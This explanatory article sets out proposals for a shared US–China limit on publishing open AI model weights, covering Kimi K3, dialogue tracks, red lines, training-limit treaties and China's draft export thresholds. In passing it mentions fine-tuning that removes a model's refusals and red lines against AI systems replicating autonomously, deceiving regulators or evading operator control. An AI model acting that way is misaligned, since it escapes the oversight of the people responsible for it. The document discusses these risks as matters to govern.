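# Proposals for a shared US–China limit on releasing AI model weights

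## What open release is and why a shared limit is discussed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Leading Chinese developers have published the weights of very large models, while the leading American developers keep their strongest systems on their own servers. Some researchers, and some American and Chinese experts in unofficial dialogues, have suggested that neither country should allow the open release of models above an agreed level of size, computing power or dangerous capability. This level is called a release threshold, and a threshold that both countries apply to their own developers is a shared limit. Neither government had adopted one by December 2026, and most proposals are still sketches.

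### Weights, and two ways of offering a model

A language model predicts what text should come next by turning the text it is given into numbers and combining them with a very large set of stored values, called weights. The weights start out more or less random. During training, the developer's computers adjust them step by step over an enormous body of text until the predictions are good. Whatever the model has learned about grammar, programming or chemistry is stored in the weights, so anyone who has the file containing them has a working model, without needing the training data or the computers used to train it.

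Releasing only a model's weights discloses less than "open source" implies in ordinary software. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reserves the term for models whose developers also disclose information about the training data and training code. Chinese usage is looser. People's Daily, in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), uses "open source" throughout but explains that for AI models the term mainly means open weights.

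Customers of a closed model generally never receive its weights, as Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. They type into a website or app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the company's computers send back answers. Because every request passes through those computers, the company can log it, refuse it, close the account behind it or switch to a different version of the model. With an open-weight model, the company gives users the file containing the weights.

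Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, shows what this involves in practice. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of its many blocks, called experts. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the model activates 16 of its 896 experts at a time. This makes it cheaper to train and run than its total size suggests. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the successor model also has 2.8 trillion parameters, but only about 104 billion active ones, or under 4 percent.

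Moonshot published K3's weights on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face on 27 July. The download is 1.56 terabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold, so most people who use K3 will rent it from a company with the right hardware. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) that seven providers were already selling access through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot need never see the requests that customers send to independent providers.

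### Why a release is final

A closed model can be withdrawn within a day because one company holds its weights. In June 2026 the US government abruptly withdrew Fable and Mythos, two models from the American developer Anthropic, as The Straits Times recalled in *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Anthropic could restore access later just as easily. Nobody can withdraw Moonshot's K3 in this way. If Hugging Face deleted the model's page, new downloads from that page would stop, but existing copies would remain. The Next Web similarly contrasts a product, which a company can withdraw, with a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

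The same difficulty applies to updates. If Anthropic finds that users can trick a model into helping with a cyberattack, it can change the model for all users at once. Moonshot can publish an improved version, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, but people who downloaded K3 in July still have the original, and anyone who finds its flaws useful has no reason to switch.

Developers of closed models train them to refuse certain requests and run separate software on their servers to watch for misuse. That software is not included when the weights are released. The refusals are part of the weights, but anyone with the file can alter them through further training, known as fine-tuning. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper wrote in The Wire China that researchers have managed to improve open models and adapt them for harmful uses in biosecurity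 and cyber with limited computing power.

A licence gives a developer back a little legal control over a model it has released. K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Moonshot could sue a large cloud provider for breaking that clause, but the clause would be of little use against a criminal group running the model on rented machines under a false name.

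The opposing camps in this debate agree on little except that release is irreversible. The companies behind a July 2026 open letter defending open weights concede, in the text that Microsoft published, that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, declined to join them but makes the same point about models from China "or anywhere else", in remarks that eWeek quotes in *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*. Amodei has an interest in making this point because his company sells closed models, but the signatories conceded it against their own interest.

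### Where the two countries' developers start

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their main systems as proprietary products, as The Indian Express reports in *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. OpenAI has published weights for its gpt-oss models and Google for its Gemma models, but the companies keep back their strongest models and sometimes basic facts about them, such as the size of Anthropic's Claude models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets vetted organisations use its models with the most advanced cyber skills to find and fix security flaws without receiving the weights.

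Moonshot, by contrast, made its flagship, K3, an open-weight model. At launch the company said K3 trailed the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but beat the others it had tested. The independent evaluator Artificial Analysis also ranked K3 third overall behind those two, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). In blind comparisons on the Arena platform, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, though Axios's *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that benchmarks from the first hours might overstate its reliability. Open models still trail the best closed ones by some months, but K3 made the gap look small enough to alarm people in Washington.

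One reason a company might give away an expensive model is limited computing capacity. Three days after K3's launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own hardware, so it can reach more users than Moonshot could serve alone. Another reason is reputation. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes Chinese developers as fast followers who gave up revenue in return for trust, brand recognition and worldwide use. Moonshot itself cites lowering the barrier to AI and giving users control over their data. Loke and Casper name two reasons for the Chinese state to favour open models: they speed up the modernisation of industry and weaken the effect of American controls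 on chip exports.

These starting positions could shift. In July 2026 Mark Witzke, who researches US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that China might come to find its most capable models too dangerous to release, especially in open form. In October China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed export controls on the weights of some very large models. The Straits Times, in *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, named K3 as an example of the size the ministries meant. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights three weeks after the proposal.

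### The argument for a shared limit

Weights published in one country are available in every country. China blocks Hugging Face, but Chinese companies' models account for 41 percent of downloads from the site. China's industry ministry puts worldwide downloads of Chinese open models above 10 billion. This is a government figure for downloads, not users, but even a small fraction of it would mean the models have spread too widely for border controls to stop them.

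If only the United States forbade its developers to publish models above some threshold, anyone who wanted an open model that strong, including people in the United States, could download a Chinese one. The rule would cost American developers customers and influence and do almost nothing to stop people with bad intentions. If only China imposed the rule, American developers could fill the gap. Each government can foresee this, so each has a reason to wait for the other. Banning the use of foreign models at home would not help much either. Amodei, as quoted by news.baeke.info (2026), rejected a ban on their use by American businesses, arguing that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

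The argument is good, but it applies less equally to the two countries than it seems to. The effect of one side stopping depends on who publishes the strongest open models, and in 2026 those were mostly Chinese. If only China stopped, the best freely available model would be noticeably weaker until somebody else caught up, whereas if only the United States stopped, it would be the same model as before. A shared limit would therefore require more of China's developers than of America's, at least for now. It would also leave out developers in third countries, such as Mistral in France, and a single release anywhere is enough to make a model available everywhere.

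Loke and Casper also argue for acting early, because rules each country makes in isolation become harder to align later. They think a serious incident involving an open model would bring a public backlash in both countries and damage the open models that both want to keep. They suggest cooperation on standards for high-risk open models, possibly followed by capability red lines, but do not call for a joint ban.

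### The argument against it

The fullest recent case for open release is the July letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft organised it, and 235 companies had signed by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and eventually OpenAI, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. The signatories were arguing against American restrictions and were not considering a treaty with China. But a shared limit would also cause the losses they describe if it were low enough to cover the models people rely on.

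Their case, which IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) prints in full, starts with cost. A start-up or university can build on a published model without training one or paying top prices for every task. Several companies can host the same model and compete on price, although most of K3's seven providers charged the same. A customer who holds the weights can keep its data on its own machines and will not lose the model if a supplier raises prices, goes bankrupt or receives a government order. That last risk is a practical one after what happened to Fable and Mythos in June.

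Open release also helps research. Outsiders can study a published model directly, look for weaknesses and test claims about it, whereas with a closed model they depend on the access the company grants. Loke and Casper also see a diplomatic advantage, because researchers in either country can examine an open model from the other without special arrangements or blind trust.

Chinese official media make much the same case. The American signatories worry about dependence on a few companies, while Xinhua describes a Western "closed" path that lets a few companies and nations monopolise AI. People's Daily stresses cheap access for developing countries and cites a Southeast Asian language model, released in Singapore and built on Alibaba's open Qwen model.

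Both camps have commercial interests, so their motives don't show which is right. Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run and Microsoft rents out the computers, while Anthropic's income depends on closed models. The more useful question is whether a powerful open model helps attackers or defenders more. The signatories say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and repair weaknesses first. That is plausible for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it quickly. Amodei, in a statement on Anthropic's website, doubts that this applies to biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. He wants models tested before release to answer the question case by case, and he says that Anthropic does not advocate banning open-weight models as a category.

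The effects of a limit depend largely on where the threshold is set. Amodei's statement, as PPC Land summarises it, describes open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. The signatories recommend efficient, specialised models for most work and frontier-scale ones only for the hardest problems. A high threshold would therefore leave most everyday use unaffected. Defenders would still lose their comparable models, and customers would lose an independent alternative among the most capable models, where the American companies are most dominant.

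### Track I and Track II

Ideas about a shared limit have come up mainly outside government, and whether talks are official affects how much weight an agreed text carries. Track I is official talks between governments, such as the AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to establish in 2026. Track II is unofficial talks between experts, typically academics, former officials and people from companies or think tanks, who cannot commit their governments.

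The participants' lack of authority is useful in some ways, because they can float an idea or admit that a test method doesn't work without the remark becoming a national position. Over several meetings, the two groups can agree on what a term like "dangerous capability" means, compare how they test for it, and learn which wording the other side will never accept. They can also take a draft home to officials who lack the time or permission to write one together.

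Track II statements are not binding. They cannot release classified test results, give one government the right to check on the other, or order Moonshot or OpenAI to withhold a model. A Track II group's endorsement of a limit is fair evidence that informed people in both countries can agree on wording, but much weaker evidence that either government would sign it. Outsiders can seldom tell whether anyone in office has read the statement.

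Some proposals do not fit clearly into either official or unofficial talks. Loke and Casper suggest a bilateral working group of policy and technical experts, informed by the leading developers in each country. It would meet regularly, and its work might later contribute to shared standards. Loke and Casper do not specify who would appoint the members. The group could negotiate for the governments if they appointed its members, but it could only advise if universities or think tanks did.

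## The proposals, from exchanging test methods to a joint ban on release

Nobody appears to have published a complete proposal for a shared limit, with a numerical threshold, a named tester and a penalty for developers who ignore it. Published ideas range from suggestions that experts compare test methods to a draft treaty that would stop both countries from training larger models. Open release comes up only in passing in many of these publications because their main subject is something else, such as humans losing control of AI.

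### Exchanging practices

The most modest proposal is for experts in each country to tell the other side how they handle dangerous models. Guest and Williams (2024) listed subjects for unofficial talks in *Topics for track IIs*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published in May 2024. They worried that participants might pass on know-how for building more dangerous systems, or accidentally reveal how capable their own country's systems are, so they looked for subjects that people can discuss using public information.

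One of those subjects is publication norms, the conventions on what AI researchers publish and what they hold back. Guest and Williams think the two sides can discuss these safely, since knowing about a norm does not make it easier to get round, whereas knowing how a company guards its weights might help someone steal them. Their discussion is more about research than weights. They come closest to a release limit in a footnote on practices that slow the spread of dangerous AI, where they cite "no unsafe open-sourcing" from a 2023 expert survey. They don't explain there what makes a release unsafe. They also note that the survey seems to have reached only experts at Western institutions, so it doesn't show what Chinese experts would accept.

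Their idea of non-proliferation also fits a release limit poorly. They want the two countries to cooperate on keeping dangerous AI from third countries, and they set aside the spread of AI between the United States and China. Published weights reach third countries and the main rival at the same time, so negotiators could not address one kind of spread without the other.

Guest and Williams point out that people could discuss red lines (things that AI developers or systems must never do) more productively if they could cite tests on unreleased models, but citing those tests would reveal what the models can do. Anyone trying to agree on a release threshold would face the same trade-off, because the developers who know most about the next generation of models have the strongest reasons to keep quiet about it.

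Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for areas where the two countries already agree. They read 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in the original languages and rated the overlap on each risk and governance method as strong, moderate or weak. They rated the overlap on both dangerous capabilities and model evaluations as moderate. Both countries want tests, but they test for different things. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank linked to the industry ministry, classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content in its safety benchmark, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much easier a model makes it to build a weapon than it already is with the internet, which specialists call marginal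 risk. A model that recites a well-known recipe for a toxic gas could therefore fail the Chinese test and pass the American one.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments try to agree on which dangers to test for and at what level a result becomes critical. They also want a subgroup on keeping advanced AI away from non-state actors, such as hacking groups, and they suggest that Track II experts compare rules based on training compute and model registration. They do not recommend a limit on open release. The subgroup would build on both countries' concern about stolen weights, which only partly applies to open release. A hacker gets the same file whether somebody steals it or the developer posts it online, but a government can oppose theft and still encourage publication. One Chinese developer in the sample, Zhipu, argued in its paper on the GLM-130B model that including more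 people is a better defence against harm than restricting access.

This study is dated because its American half relies heavily on Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded, and because it uses documents collected in April 2024, when Chinese open models had far less reach than they do now.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another think tank, similarly asked the two countries in July 2026, when official talks were in prospect, to share how they test for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading a human operator's control. It would leave the less sensitive parts to Track II, and warns that in some areas working out how to test for a capability comes close to working out how to build it. On the Chinese side, a November 2025 commentary in China Daily, a state-owned English-language newspaper, favoured joint work on risk evaluation and incident response, though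 "maybe not on AI regulation". Its reasoning was partly commercial, since a serious failure in either country could bring sweeping restrictions, and third countries might start demanding their own duplicate tests.

Even exchanges like these are slow. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing had been meeting in neutral countries for five years when they discussed the first six entries in a glossary of AI terms, at their ninth meeting in February 2024. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* lists the terms, which were military ones such as "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems". The two teams compared their governments' existing definitions and did not try to write common ones. They agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi affirmed this principle later that year. The other topics the teams suggested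 for officials to discuss included AI-aided pathogens and attacks on hospitals and power grids, but not open release.

### Shared standards and red lines

Loke and Casper, in their June 2026 article for The Wire China, go further and are among the few who write specifically about open-weight models. They suggest a working group that would move from exchanging practices to shared standards. Any later red lines would cover closed models as well as open ones. They argue that none of this needs to begin with a treaty, and each country has already started on its own. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, urged developers of open models to look harder for security flaws. A government-affiliated Chinese think tank has checked 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates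 AI models, has tested DeepSeek's models for unsafe behaviour and compared them with American models.

Loke and Casper do not say what makes a model high-risk, who would test it, or what would happen to a developer that published one anyway. Their best argument for starting with open models is that foreign researchers can easily inspect them. This is little help with a release limit, because testers would have to examine a model before publication, when foreigners have no more access to an open-weight model than to a closed one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to releasing weights instead of a choice between open and closed. The tiers could give shared standards some structure, but the paper is not a proposal for the two governments.

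Scientists have been drawing red lines in Track II meetings for longer. The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere since 2023. Siddiqui and colleagues describe two of the resulting statements. At Ditchley, in England, the scientists called for coordinated global action on AI risks. In Beijing, they set red lines, including against AI systems replicating autonomously or deceiving regulators. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes other passages, including a call for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

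None of these passages limits open release. The red lines concern what a system does, so they would apply equally to Anthropic's models and Moonshot's. A government could turn one of them into a release rule by forbidding developers to publish any model that can replicate itself. It would first have to decide how to test for that ability, and whether the ban covers models that gain it only after a user fine-tunes them.

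*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that some American commentators want the governments themselves to take up red lines or limits. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for a crisis mechanism with red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Beijing has little reason to accept an aim that McGuire describes in such lopsided terms.

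### Certification before hosting

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, makes a more concrete proposal in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026). A neutral technical body would write safety standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test all models against them, including open ones. The United States would then require companies that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and the cloud providers, to check that a foreign open model had passed before hosting it. MacCarthy hopes that China would adopt a similar system or rely on the American one.

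This amounts to a release threshold that applies to the platforms instead of the developers. It would start as an American rule and become a shared limit only if China copied it. MacCarthy does not name the standards body or suggest a pass mark. He wants the tests to cover every model, but his hosting rule mentions only foreign models. If he intends that, an American open model that failed could stay on Hugging Face while a Chinese one that failed could not, and Chinese officials would almost certainly notice the difference.

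He thinks banning Chinese models would be costly and offers certification as an alternative. By one analyst's count, Chinese open models accounted for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, and American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash have built them into their services. But on 4 August, three weeks after his article, the White House told leading American companies that Chinese open-weight models would not have to undergo government testing under its new safety framework, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

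### Defining a "genuine security threat"

In the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz wrote for officials preparing a ministerial meeting on AI that September. Their subject is the speed of AI development, which they want both countries to moderate so that research on controlling AI can keep up. They ask for five things:

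- an emergency line for urgent safety concerns
- a definition of "genuine security threat"
- a regular working group, with the date of its next meeting
- a joint declaration that both countries will publish their research on AI alignment and control
- a joint statement by the two presidents

The definition matters most for open release, and its wording comes from China. Shortly before the meeting, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the talks. CCTV called for the two sides to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. It also mentioned American discussions about getting China to restrict models with dangerous capabilities, and asked whether Washington should not first investigate its own companies, particularly Anthropic.

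A model like K3 raises concerns on both sides of that line. The White House accuses Chinese developers of distillation, or copying American models by training on their answers, which is mainly a commercial grievance. American officials also have a security concern, that criminals or terrorists will get hold of powerful models. A Chinese negotiator could fairly ask which concern had prompted a request to keep K3's successors closed, and an agreed definition would give both sides a way to answer.

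The Center for American Progress offers no draft definition, but advises the governments to start with a narrow one and widen it over time. A narrow definition would be easier to sign but less likely to cover any model that a Chinese company wants to publish soon. The record of the Brookings and Tsinghua teams suggests that one ministerial meeting would not make much progress on a definition, and Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that "loss of control" alone has many different definitions in China.

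Conner and his co-authors also want the working group to find out what China means by "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. They are more hopeful about CCTV's demand that America restrain its own companies first, which they think has mostly been met. That seems generous, because CCTV asked for published rules and third-party audits. Washington did restrict Anthropic's Fable and Mythos while exempting Chinese open models, but the administration's testing framework was still secret when they wrote, and the audits they cite, under an Illinois law, don't start until 2028.

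The two governments would also need to decide who applies an agreed definition, however precise it is. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release. In China, the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army all have a stake, but the government has not clearly given any of them the authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

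### Treaties that limit training

Other proposals would limit what developers may train, which would indirectly settle much of the question of release. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed text. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that thinks AI far smarter than humans would plausibly cause human extinction. Their treaty would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

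The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and be the first members of the council that governs it. The treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. To check compliance, the coalition would track AI chips from the factory onwards and place inspectors in data centres. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition could use economic sanctions to bring in countries that refuse to join.

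The proposal sets the ceiling low because nobody knows how much computing power produces a dangerous model. It requires worldwide coverage because, by its estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if America stopped alone. If only America and China stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

The treaty has a numerical limit, testers and at least the outline of a penalty, but they apply to training, not release. The effect on open models would still be severe. By the drafters' figures, the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Under the treaty, neither company could train another model at that scale, so neither could publish one. The ceiling would not by itself stop a developer from publishing a smaller model, or one trained before the treaty took effect.

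The limit on chips would also affect users. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, hold about 1.3 terabytes, less than the 1.56 terabytes of K3's weights. Anyone could keep a copy of K3, but they would probably need a monitored data centre to run it at a useful speed.

The drafters acknowledge that the treaty would mean forgoing useful advances, giving up the American lead and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. Scher and colleagues (2026) repeated in the conference version, published in July, that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

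The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a second design, *AI 2040*, that month. *AI 2040* presents its scenario, "Plan A", as a recommendation, not a prediction. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to *AI 2040*, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries would take joint control of the supply of AI chips, find almost all the existing ones (the group estimates 98.5 percent) and move them into data centres that each side's auditors could inspect.

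Companies could keep training models there under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the most gifted humans. Alexander's account has no explicit rule on publishing weights, but the security arrangements would rule it out for the strongest models. The data centres would have so little bandwidth that copying the weights out would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives. People everywhere could use the models, but only in the way customers use closed models today.

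According to Plan A, China would agree because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. That reasoning leaves out what Chinese developers would give up. They have won users abroad largely by letting people download their models, and under Plan A the best models would sit in data centres that American auditors inspect. The promise of access for everyone might make up for some of this. Semafor found the plan more optimistic about economic growth than its critics suggest, but said it reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.

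The table sets the main proposals side by side, in rough order of how much they ask.

| Proposal | Request | Bearing on open weights | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest and Williams, May 2024 | Track II talks on safe subjects, including publication norms | Slight | What makes open-sourcing "unsafe" |
| Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025 | Agreement on what to test for and on red lines | Indirect, through a subgroup on non-state actors | Figures and testers |
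| MacCarthy and Schonander, July 2026 | Regular technical exchange without bargaining | Technical security only | When trust would allow talk of release limits |
| Loke and Casper, June 2026 | Working group, then shared standards, perhaps red lines | Direct | "High-risk", testers and penalties |
| MacCarthy, July 2026 | American safety certificate before platforms host foreign open models | Direct | Pass mark, standards body, China's part |
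| Center for American Progress, September 2026 | Definition of a genuine security threat, working group on joint testing | Indirect | The definition itself |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP | No new models above the ceiling to publish | A separate threshold for release |
| Plan A, July 2026 | Shared capability ceiling in jointly audited data centres | Rules out publishing the strongest models | An explicit rule on weights, in Astral Codex Ten's account |

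### The advice to keep open models out of the talks

In their Brookings commentary of 14 July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander say they want the official dialogue to be a regular exchange between technical specialists, with no trading of concessions. They would welcome discussion of how to make open models safer, because nobody yet knows how to build safeguards that survive when users modify the weights. But they think it would be a mistake for Washington to use the talks to press China to restrict open release.

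They expect Beijing to see such pressure as a disguised attempt to hold back Chinese industry, since Chinese companies publish their models to spread them at home and abroad. Washington would also be asking for limits that the United States does not place on open models itself. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages such models for their "geostrategic value". The two authors also reject offering China better chips in return for limiting its open models.

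They recommend what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls parallel action, rather than bargaining. Each government shares what it has learned and then acts on its own judgement, without making any step conditional on the other's. Their model is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. Both leaders already wanted humans to keep control of launch decisions, and diplomats negotiated only when and how to say so.

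Events since July partly support this advice. CCTV's post shows how quickly Beijing connects a request to restrict models with commercial rivalry. The export controls that China's ministries proposed in October suggest that Beijing will at least consider limits it designs itself. MacCarthy wrote, prematurely, in his certification article that China was moving towards closing its most capable models. Moonshot published K3's weights 13 days later.

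The nuclear comparison is imperfect, however, because a country benefits from keeping humans in charge of its own missiles whatever its rival does, but gains much less from a limit on open release if it adopts one alone. Parallel action does not change that, though at best each government might become more willing to act once it has seen the other's test results and trusts them.

It would also be hard for the governments to keep open models off the agenda, which they have already partly set. After the May summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the purpose of the talks was to agree on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. According to Loke and Casper, American media reported that the misuse of open-source tools was one of three AI topics planned for the summit itself. Criminal groups can download open models without having to steal them, so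 officials could make little progress toward Bessent's stated goal without discussing open models.

MacCarthy and Schonander say release restrictions might eventually enter the dialogue, after gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust, but they do not say how either government could tell that the time had come. If Loke and Casper are right about acting early, waiting has a downside, since Moonshot published two very large models in the five months after their article appeared.

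## Thresholds set by training compute, model size or ranking

Testing what a model can do takes time, and two laboratories can disagree about the result. A threshold is easier to apply if it is based on something the developer already knows, such as the computing power used in training or the number of parameters, or on something anyone can look up, such as the model's place in public rankings. Scher and colleagues use training compute in their draft treaty, though to limit training instead of release. Announcement 48, the export controls that China's commerce and science ministries proposed in October 2026, uses all three measures. It would bind only exporters in China, but it is the closest either government has come to setting a numerical threshold for release.

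### What Announcement 48 covers

MOFCOM and the science ministry keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export from China, or may export only with a licence. They have revised it repeatedly since 2001, in recent years mostly to add ways of processing rare earths and making magnets and batteries, according to ChinaTalk. On 16 October they proposed 40 more entries, 23 of them on AI. In July, the Financial Times had reported that regulators were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers abroad, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

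Six of the AI entries would be outright bans and 17 would require a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The bans include AI that writes and disguises malicious code for attacks on critical systems, and high-performance agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) for settings such as defence. The weights of large models would mostly require a licence.

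The entry on large models applies to their "core technology". Besides weights, this means key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture design and methods of speeding up training and use. A model comes under the entry if it has any one of these:

- training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- "global leading" ability, which the ministries define as a place in the world's top ten

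The controls apply to technology that leaves China, so the way a company sells a model matters as much as the model itself. The technology site IT之家 reprints the MOFCOM spokesperson's answers on these distinctions in full in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Foreigners could use a restricted model through an app or an API, and the developer would not need a licence. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export even if the Chinese developer owned the servers, but in that case the developer could get a licence automatically. Lightweight versions that run on a customer's own device would be exempt. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that the ministry has not defined these versions in detail, so a developer might try to pass off a compressed copy of its flagship as one.

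### Whether one criterion is enough

Press reports differ on how the criteria fit together. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, wrote that the controls cover models that were trained on "important data" and also have at least 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. On that reading, Moonshot would need a licence for a model as large as K3 only if it had trained the model on such data. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

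Lawyers read the draft differently. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, whose article cites the official annex, call the compute, size and ranking criteria alternatives and treat important data as a separate entry. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, also joins the criteria with "or" and lists important data separately. ChinaTalk's writers, who spent three days on the draft, say any one of the three thresholds is enough.

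This reading is almost certainly right, because the data entry has its own exemptions, which would make little sense as part of a size test. A developer could export a model trained on important data if that data made up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data, provided that it had not substantially improved research ability in the field concerned, the developer had taken the necessary security measures, and the model did not reproduce the data in its answers. Important data that is lawfully available to the public would not count. Jincheng Tongda & Neal add that a model exempt under the data entry could still need a licence because of its size.

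If the ministries count in tokens, the 0.1 percent threshold would allow a model trained on 40 trillion tokens to include 40 billion tokens of important data. For "core data", a more sensitive category, the draft bans export outright. Both data entries would apply to models of any size, even if the data itself never left China.

### Training compute

The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more.

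Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B is a mixture-of-experts model. Its name gives its size as 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. Training a model of this size on 40 trillion tokens, an assumed figure, would take 6 × 95 billion × 40 trillion, or about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is less than a quarter of the 10²⁶ FLOP compute threshold, although the model is well over the size threshold. Reaching the compute threshold would take about 175 trillion tokens.

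| Model, trained on 40 trillion tokens | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute | Meets size test | Meets compute test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No |
| A slightly smaller version | 1.9 trillion | 95 billion | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No | No |
| The example without experts | 2.4 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Yes |

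The result agrees with outside estimates. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, that the Chinese models with the most training compute used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. No Chinese model released by 20 October was thought to have reached 10²⁶. Chinese developers are short of computing power and use the mixture-of-experts design to save it, so a compute threshold makes their models look weaker than they are.

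The figure of 10²⁶ originated in the United States. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to decide which developers had to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on the most advanced AI, uses it to decide which developers must publish their plans for managing severe risks. Neither rule stops a developer from publishing weights. MOFCOM says it drew on international practice in drafting the catalogue entries, but does not name a particular American rule.

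A third American rule, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, did control weights, but only those of closed models. It also used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May. 赛迪智库's *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a Chinese think tank's translation hosted on a MOFCOM server, describes the control as applying to certain advanced closed-weight models with civilian and military uses. US officials were trying to stop companies from exporting secret weights, and weights that anyone could download were no longer secret. Even if Chinese and American negotiators both proposed 10²⁶ FLOP, they would still lack a common rule on open release.

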